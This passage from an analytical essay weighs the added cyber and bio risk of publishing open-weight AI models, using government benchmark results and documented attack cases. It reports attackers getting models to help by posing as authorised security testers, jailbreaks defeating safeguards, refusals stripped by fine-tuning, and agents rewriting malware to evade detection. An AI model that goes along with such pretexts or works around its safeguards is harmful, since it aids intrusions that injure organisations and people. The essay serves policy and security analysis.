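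Amodei replied to the charge of regulatory capture in August. He said that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and pointed to exemptions for developers with low revenue, low training costs or less capable models. In July 2025, for instance, Anthropic proposed transparency rules for companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research and capital spending, according to PPC Land. Amodei also said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while addressing their specific risks.

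This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but a weaker one for open models, because the ones that threaten Anthropic's business come from companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai and are close to the frontier, where the exemptions no longer apply. AI Frontiers describes a "regulatory cliff" in which an open developer is safe until its model becomes competitive and then faces liability it has no clear way to limit.

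Kahn defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has strict food rules and more than 3,000 restaurants, which shows that safety rules and competition can coexist. But a health inspector checks the restaurant's kitchen and doesn't hold the chef responsible for what strangers do with the recipe. Requiring AI developers to test a model before release is like inspecting the kitchen, and it costs open and closed developers similar amounts. Requiring them to monitor every user favours closed companies, because only they can comply.

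### What the signatories stand to gain

The letter's supporters have money at stake too. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of Nvidia's big customers, are trying to rely on it less, partly by building their own chips. Forlini (2026) suggests in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that users of open models could become Nvidia's main customers over time. Cloud companies such as Microsoft can rent out servers to people who run open models.

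Replit, which sells a programming tool built on other companies' models, would like those models to be cheaper. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Venture capital firms invest in many companies in Replit's position. Two such firms, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, signed the letter. They were also represented by a third signatory, the American Innovators Network, a lobby group they had helped to found in 2025, as Huxiu noticed. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed.

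OpenAI's interest is less obvious, since it mostly sells closed models. Forlini suspects the company fears that the government will decide which models companies may offer. OpenAI had just needed to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

Commercial interest predicts most companies' positions fairly well, so a company's position is weak evidence of whether open release is safe. The list of signatories shows how many businesses would benefit from cheap, adaptable models, but not that all 270 organisations have examined the risk of a pandemic.

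### Who has to prove what

The two sides are closer on testing than their dispute suggests. AI Frontiers concedes that an open model is easier to misuse than an otherwise identical closed one, and would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release if it proved necessary. Developers would share the results with government institutes and document their reasons for releasing the model. Amodei also wants testing before release.

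The AI Frontiers commentary and Amodei disagree about what should happen when tests are inconclusive. The commentary would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if evidence showed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. Amodei would give the government the power to block a release. The commentary's default looked safer in August 2025, when its author could write that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Eight months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. A rule that requires strong evidence before restricting a model can work if the evidence is available before the weights are published, but models are improving so quickly that a developer may publish first.

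## How much risk an open release adds

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to estimate the marginal risk. Attacks that would have happened anyway, with a closed model, an older open one or no AI at all, don't count towards it. As a formula:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it keeps them private

Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, weighted by how likely each one is. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) assessed open models in this way. It proposed that anyone who claims a marginal risk should name the threat, establish how much of the harm already happens, list the existing defences, show evidence that open models add to the harm, ask how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. It concluded that the research of the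 time was too weak to establish the marginal risk of open models. The research has improved only a little since then. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.ai, finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was already available.

### A worked example

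The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that attackers would cause two extra serious incidents a month with a newly published model. If the developer kept the weights private, the same attackers would misuse closed models and cause one extra incident a month anyway. In five months, another company will publish an equally capable model whatever this developer does, and from then on attackers have the same tools either way. The difference therefore lasts five months:

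(2 − 1) incidents a month × 5 months = 5 incidents

The release adds five incidents, although attackers would use the model in ten over those five months.

The estimate is very sensitive to the inputs. If nobody could misuse closed models, the release would add ten incidents. If the rival's model were due in a week, it would add about a quarter of an incident. The release could even reduce the number of incidents if defenders used the published model to prevent more incidents than attackers caused with it.

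The marginal risk of a particular release depends on how soon another open model would have provided the same ability, and on how much attackers can get out of closed models in the meantime. Most of the tests described below instead measure the lag between closed and open models, because it is much easier to measure. This lag is easy to confuse with the five months in the example.

### How twelve correct estimates can mislead

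The small increases that Bengio and colleagues worry about can add up even if every developer does the calculation correctly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that twelve companies have equally capable models and plan to publish them one month apart, and that one incident occurs each month once any of the models is public. If the first company held back, the second would publish a month later, so the first concludes that its own release adds one incident. Each of the other eleven concludes that its release adds nothing, because an equal model is already available. Their estimates add up to one incident, but if all twelve had waited a year, there would have been twelve fewer.

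None of the companies made a mistake by taking the others' plans as given, since each controls only its own model. But a government considering a rule for all twelve should compare the year with the rule to the year without it, and count twelve incidents. How many the rule would actually prevent depends on how many of the companies it can bind.

Tse and colleagues want developers to catch gradual increases in risk by periodically reviewing whether the overall trend should change their threshold for release. They would also base the amount of scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that overtakes them would get the most intensive testing and outside audits, one that equals them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get lighter checks. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, which would have to follow it.

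### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model for harmful uses to estimate marginal risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could modify a model like gpt-oss but not build one from scratch. They removed the refusals from the larger gpt-oss model and trained it further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They then compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

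On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four more tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but did not advance them much.

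Stronger open models have since replaced gpt-oss, so the scores are out of date. The study's design is still unusually good because OpenAI estimated what a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss and compared this with what attackers already had. OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so it probably understated what attackers could already do and overstated what gpt-oss would add. That makes the reassuring conclusion more credible, although OpenAI was judging its own product.

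### The hacking lag in summer 2026

Government institutes have since run several detailed tests of open models, mainly on hacking. In July 2026, AISI compared two of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities, attacking websites and breaking codes. Eighteen of the tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually required an expert with more than ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

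AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about as far along as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even at release.

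AISI combined its results for GLM-5.2 to estimate a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. The institute gives less weight to the network results, partly because it has only a few networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task.

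Open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt on the network that used 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. AISI used other hosting companies for the open models, so an attacker's actual costs might differ.

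The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking, but its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much can change in four months. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model is given a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, level with the best models of February. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, scored 57%.

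The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, which scored 24% this time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76%. The gap was widest at the most serious level, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The leading US models reached that level in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it in none.

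In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own if someone gave it a way in.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

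Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the release of its weights would be delayed for two weeks while Z.ai tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners would get access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's measurement, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than twice that of GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

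In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it expected other models to gain the same abilities. Its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reported that this had now happened. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%), according to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026). The difference could easily be due to chance. If the test is fair, an ability that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release became available for download less than five months after Anthropic's limited release.

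Z.ai and Anthropic both had reason to make GLM-5.3 look powerful, since Z.ai wanted customers and Anthropic sells closed models. CAISI had neither motive, and it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a 17 September assessment quoted by Fasano and colleagues. That is evidence of a real advance, but a model could be the best open one without nearly equalling Mythos Preview.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, which gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the strongest result Irregular had seen from an open model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. On this evidence, GLM-5.3 could be as much as eight months behind closed models, while Anthropic's figures suggest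 a gap of less than five months.

Irregular also found that memorized code can inflate a model's score. It planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code memorized from training had helped the model. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what the testers changed. This would not help an attacker find an unknown flaw in real software, because the memorized copy contains the same flaw. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorization probably distorts estimates of how dangerous models are more than it distorts comparisons between open and closed models.

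| Model | Weights published | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 21% to 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 54% (Z.ai's figure) | – |
| Best US closed models, July 2026 | No | 76% | 28.5 |

These three releases are a real example of small steps adding up. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 at hacking after about six weeks, and GLM-5.3 overtook Kimi K3 about a month later. Z.ai could have argued in June that someone else would soon release a better hacking model, and Moonshot could have argued the same in July. Both would have been right, but by the end of August the best open model's hacking score had more than doubled.

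### What attackers can actually use

These comparisons can understate the marginal risk of an open release. CAISI and AISI tested closed models with the providers' filters switched off to measure the models' full abilities, but a criminal with an ordinary account has to get past those filters. An open model that is four months behind in these tests may therefore be the most capable one he can use.

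CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without an obviously criminal purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the joint UK-US tests either. The non-profit SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

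Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in making that claim, but SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 is consistent with it. Other closed models are easier to misuse. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of general-purpose jailbreak prompts for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

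In the worked example, better safeguards on closed models would reduce the one incident a month that happens even without the open release. This would raise the marginal risk of the release, because attackers gain more from downloading the model when they have fewer alternatives. To calculate its model's marginal risk, a developer therefore needs to know how well its closed competitors police their customers, as well as how capable its own model is.

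The baseline should also include human skill and tools other than large models, because a new open model adds less risk when attackers can already do or buy more without it. Human researchers can already find many of the bugs that models such as Mythos find, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The security firm Aisle claimed in June that its own AI system outperformed Mythos in several tests.

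### Thinner evidence in biology

The 2026 tests give much less information about biology than about hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI scored only whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a fluent but useless answer would count against the model as much as a dangerous one. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.2's refusals are weak, but little evidence of how much biology it knows.

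SaferAI did compare biological ability, and its estimate of a few months is the more worrying finding. However, The Next Web's summary doesn't give the number of tasks or the scores, so it is hard to know how much to trust the estimate.

CAISI's general science tests offer a rough clue. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93%. On olympiad-style problems in the same sciences, they scored 75% and 83%. So GLM-5.2 was much closer to the frontier in science than in hacking. But these are exam questions, and someone who wanted to make a pathogen would need help troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI's 2025 study tested that more directly, but on a model that is now well out of date.

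The hacking results don't show how capable a model is in biology either. AISI explicitly warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests. A developer could train a model heavily on hacking without changing its biology abilities, as Z.ai may have done with GLM-5.3.

### What sets the lag

Limited access to chips is the most familiar explanation for why the best open models trail the best closed ones. Most of the strongest open developers are Chinese, and the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Pukar Hamal, chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios in June that China lacked both the "bleeding-edge chips" and the huge amounts of data it would need to compete at the frontier.

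Distillation can shorten a developer's lag behind a stronger model but not remove it. A developer that trains on the stronger model's answers can skip some of the work of discovering how to produce them, but it still has to wait until that model is on sale, collect the answers and train on them.

The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. He also alleged that the company had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to American export controls. The article includes no reply from Moonshot.

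Moonshot had little time to use Fable 5's answers in training Kimi K3. Because of the June export order, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. That is enough time to collect many answers for a last round of training, but not to build a model around them. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, but that would be a different accusation.

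The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would include a lot of ordinary programming and very little about building attacks. This is plausible, but Kimi K3 would have shown the same pattern if Moonshot had not trained it for hacking.

Judging by GLM-5.3, training a model for hacking can quickly make it much better at it. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, with about 700 billion weights, and the ExploitBench score more than doubled within about two months. Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 to additional training, which included practice at finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. Further training usually needs far less computing power than training a new base model, so chip restrictions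 may delay a particular skill, such as hacking, less than they delay the next generation of models.

The estimated lag of four to seven months also depends partly on how long a few American companies wait to release their closed models, because AISI counts from the release date. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept a model private for another three months, the measured lag would shrink by three months even though open developers had not improved.

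### What the benchmarks leave out

The simulated network is easier to attack than a real one would usually be. UK AISI and CAISI note that it has no active defenders or security software, and that a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure that a route through the network exists, and the model starts with a foothold inside. Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten. If an attacker can keep trying without consequences, that 10% success rate is almost as useful as a 70% one. On a well-monitored network, however, the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attack.

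The same tests may also underestimate open models because of how the models were set up. AISI did not try to adapt them or draw out their best performance, so it thinks its results are slightly too low. CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, and Irregular used the official version of GLM-5.3. A skilled attacker could adapt a model and remove its refusals, which is why OpenAI altered gpt-oss before testing it. Tse and colleagues argue that any developer planning an open release should do the same, because the risk depends on the most dangerous version that somebody else could make.

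They also think the largest open models are mainly a risk in the hands of well-resourced attackers, since running and modifying them takes a lot of hardware and expertise. But only one group has to remove a model's safeguards, and it can then share the modified version for people with much less skill to download.

Hacking benchmarks also cover only part of a criminal's work. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes how attackers buy stolen access from brokers, move money and trade tools in underground markets. He argues that no single task limits most of these criminal businesses. If so, a model that builds attacks twice as well won't produce twice as many victims. His conclusion is still alarming, because he thinks AI agents that criminals run privately could help at many stages of an operation at once. A model with a mediocre ExploitBench score might be very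 useful for this. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a similar worry among security researchers, who noticed that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as its closed rivals.

Nobody has found a reliable way to convert a benchmark score into a number of incidents, so the "two incidents a month" in the worked example has no measured equivalent. By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, according to Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. This is only mildly reassuring because victims often don't know which tools an attacker used, and developers receive no records from private copies of their models.

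## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A browser maker can search its code for flaws with the same AI model that a criminal would use to attack it. If the company finds and repairs a flaw first, the criminal can't exploit it. The harm a model adds therefore depends partly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. Most of the evidence comes from hacking, where both sides have been using capable models for at least a year.

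### Attacks run on closed models

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state tried to break into about 30 organisations, including banks, technology companies and government agencies. The group got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security firm carrying out defensive tests. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work on its own, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

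Within a year, spies, criminals and political activists were all working this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian-speaking espionage group, which targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers, had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. Defenders used to slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, because building new ones took time, but this group could replace its tools quickly.

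Some of the attackers were not experienced professionals. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates. The group had Claude search for flaws in network and security products around the clock, and one of its automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month. A French-speaking activist working alone used Claude to attack European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, some including people's political opinions.

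Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are. They do show that attackers can still use closed models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and says their safeguards make them much less useful for it. That may be right, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about two months of the period, Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and a provider can report only the misuse it notices.

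Stolen API keys make misuse harder to notice because the attacker's traffic looks to the provider like the customer's own. They also give the attacker free computing. One activist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Attacks run on open models

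The best-documented case involving an open-weight model was mostly a failure. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes, an open-source agent program that lets a model run commands and search the web. In a session on 7 May 2026, the model chose its own targets, downloaded published attack code and tried to use it against two kinds of automation software. Every attempt failed because the targets lacked the settings the attacks required. The hacker did better with conventional methods, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems.

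This hacker used DeepSeek's own API rather than a private copy of its published weights, so DeepSeek could have blocked the requests. OpenAI refused requests that broke its rules and disabled an account it believes belonged to the same campaign. The case is therefore better evidence about weak safeguards at a provider than about the risks of publishing weights.

In August, the Israeli security firm Dream reported an attack on Taiwanese government systems. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* called it the first publicly known autonomous AI hack of a government. Over four days in July, AI agents compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. Taiwan later confirmed an AI-assisted campaign from overseas but did not attribute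 it to China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646*.

News reports described the attack as the work of open-source AI, but only the software around the model may have been open source. The attackers used two agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, which can also work with closed models. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that they used eight open-source models. It also quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, who points out that Dream never identified the model and that up to eight agents worked at once. The report of eight models may therefore be a misreading of the number of agents. The attackers got past the model's guardrails by calling the work an authorised security test, much as the 2025 group had done with Claude.

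Hogue-Spears found nothing new in the methods. The agents got in through familiar mistakes, such as passwords based on employee numbers and a system that accepted login tokens without checking their signatures. Dream adds that the attackers had to tune the agents carefully, so a less skilled group with the same software might have achieved much less.

In a case reported at the end of August, attackers used both an open and a closed model. Researchers at Hunt found logs showing that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the commands while DeepSeek V4-Pro planned the attacks and wrote scripts, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The attackers may have split the work because DeepSeek's model refuses less often than Claude.

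*Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, reports that hackers more than doubled their volume of attacks with DeepSeek's help. An AI system wrote the entry's summary. The number of victims may not have risen as much as the number of attacks.

### Whether logs deter attackers

Joshua Saxe, who founded the team at Meta that tests models for hacking ability, thinks privacy is a large part of what open weights give attackers. A criminal using a closed model had to keep setting up fake accounts, trick the model into helping, and accept that the provider was recording everything. If the provider later noticed the misuse, it could learn the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe argued in June that GLM-5.2 had removed this risk, because a criminal could run it privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips. He expected a black market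 in access to private copies, like those that already exist for malware and stolen passwords.

The recorded cases support part of this argument. Anthropic's logs let it reconstruct its attackers' tools and targets in detail, which nobody could have done if the attackers had used a private copy. But logging didn't deter those attackers from using Claude. It also didn't deter the hacker in Zhuhai from sending requests straight to DeepSeek, although that hacker did route traffic to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through a proxy. Logs probably do more to expose attackers than to deter them, and defenders would lose that exposure if attackers moved to private copies.

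In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), Saxe nevertheless opposes restricting open models, arguing that restrictions won't stop these abilities from spreading. He wants American companies to release stronger open models because he thinks it is more dangerous for the world's servers to run on models that China indirectly controls. He also thinks defenders have the better position because they outnumber attackers, own far more chips, and can check their software before anyone else sees it. In his view, AI adds less to what skilled attackers can do because they can already get into almost any organisation.

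That last point doesn't cover unskilled attackers. In *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview, Saxe himself suggests that weaker state hacking programmes might gain more than the best ones, since they could use agents instead of spending a decade training people.

### A quiet September and a noisy October

Nathan Lambert went further on 6 October, writing in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* that the world "would have been more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of what was already happening. His evidence was that little had visibly changed in the month since the release of GLM-5.3, which had roughly the same abilities as Mythos. He quoted and reconsidered the piece at the end of October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Others had predicted much worse.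 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos.

Lambert's argument doesn't account for the head start that defenders had. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, selected defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos to find flaws. If an equally capable open model had been released in April, attackers could have used it on software that nobody had searched in this way. A lack of serious attacks in September could therefore mean either that Mythos was never so dangerous or that the delay helped.

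A run of serious flaws followed, which people online called "Black October". The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, leaked to the public before fixes were ready. Arghire's *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (2026) reported that hackers had attacked the Alpine Linux project through a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing code. The flaw let them run programs on the server without logging in.

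On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his claim but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly period of turbulence. He described an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He pointed out that a criminal would still have to put such a page online and get people to open it.

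Neither month is strong evidence about open models, since victims and developers rarely learn which model an attacker used. Investigators learned about the AI in the Zhuhai, Taiwan and Hunt cases because they found the attackers' files online, and more careful attackers would leave much less to find. In the Zhuhai case, the AI agent had exposed the files by starting a file server in the wrong folder.

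A month without a publicly reported attack can be weak evidence that criminals aren't using GLM-5.3 in serious attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that they are. If they are, she thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody will publicly trace an attack to the model in its first month. After a month with no such report, her estimate should fall to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44%.

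October's disclosures are just as hard to interpret, because defenders with AI also find and announce more flaws, so a rise may mean that repairs are on the way. Still, the absence of widespread outages in September is evidence against the most extreme predictions, since people would have noticed weeks of them without checking logs. It is weaker evidence against predictions of slower harm. Saxe told ChinaTalk that he sees no reason why a ransomware gang in Belarus would adopt AI faster than the consulting firm Deloitte.

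### Project Glasswing's head start

Anthropic limited the April release of Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The strategy has five steps:

1. Anthropic keeps the weights and lets selected defenders use the model.
2. The defenders search important software for flaws.
3. They check each finding and report it to the people who maintain the software.
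4. The maintainers write, test and publish a repair.
5. Users install the repair before attackers get a comparable model.

Attackers can still exploit a flaw that is at step 3 or 4 when the comparable model arrives. AISI likewise treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to act, and wants those with access to the best closed systems to use them before the same abilities become available without safeguards. For Mythos Preview, that period ended in late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

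The search went quickly. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding them is only step 2, and the later steps are likely to take longer.

More computing power speeds up the search for flaws much more than it speeds up their repair. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, must work out whether a report is real and then write a fix that doesn't break anything else. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the fix. The software developer jyn writes in *a year to fix security* that deploying the fixes is the hard part that remains.

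Publishing a patch also helps attackers for a while. They can compare the old and new code, work out what the flaw was and attack anyone who hasn't updated. ExploitBench measures a similar skill. Anthropic lists the race to exploit newly patched flaws among the ways criminals choose victims. As open models improve at exploiting such flaws, users have less time to install each patch.

Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a much shorter version of the same strategy. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Two weeks may be long enough to test a model's safeguards, but it is probably far too short for maintainers to fix thousands of flaws and for users to install the fixes.

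### What defenders gain from access

Open models have helped defenders too. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it also opened a public disclosure site. According to Axios, Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use. Z.ai also offers to scan open-source projects at their maintainers' request. The flaw counts are Z.ai's own and, like Anthropic's 10,000, they measure how many flaws were found, not how many were fixed.

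A defender could have found many of the same flaws with a closed model. Open weights matter more when a closed model refuses to help, as happened to Hugging Face after its breach in July. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to review more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Nvidia cited this case when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July with 37 members, not including Anthropic, according to The Next Web.

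Security professionals have also campaigned for access to closed models. According to The Next Web, the roughly 100 who signed the June letter against the Fable 5 order included Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook; Katie Moussouris of Luta Security; and Joe Levy, chief executive of Sophos. They demanded that the government reverse the order and wrote that it had acted "without any real risk to justify it".

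The letter is good evidence that working defenders value strong models, but not that they want the weights published. The signatories wanted Fable 5 back with its filters, logs and account checks. Saxe's view of closed models is similar. He told ChinaTalk that Washington had judged Mythos and GPT-5.6 by how well they could find bugs, when it should have looked at how people were using such models. He said defenders were fixing tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers mostly relied on deceiving people and on known bugs.

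In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean the agencies no longer think it possible to reserve powerful hacking tools for well-meaning users.

### Repair, early access and the kind of attack

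If attackers get the same tools, defenders gain most where they can fix flaws quickly. Saxe recalls that a team at Google found and fixed thousands of bugs, he thinks in the Chrome browser, apparently before attackers could exploit them. Google owns that code and can send updates to its users. A regional hospital network may have two people maintaining all its computers, one of whom has learned some security. If they haven't installed last year's updates, discovering new flaws won't protect them from criminals who can use a cheap open model to exploit the old ones. Saxe thinks AI could eventually favour defenders overall, but he expects small organisations like this to remain the usual victims.

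Who gets early access matters for the same reason. The hospital has nobody to run Mythos, but it benefits if its software suppliers can use the model and send out fixes automatically. Saxe would also give security vendors access. But each additional participant is another organisation attackers can steal from. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days while trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. The group didn't reach the model, but it had already stolen working API keys from one AI vendor.

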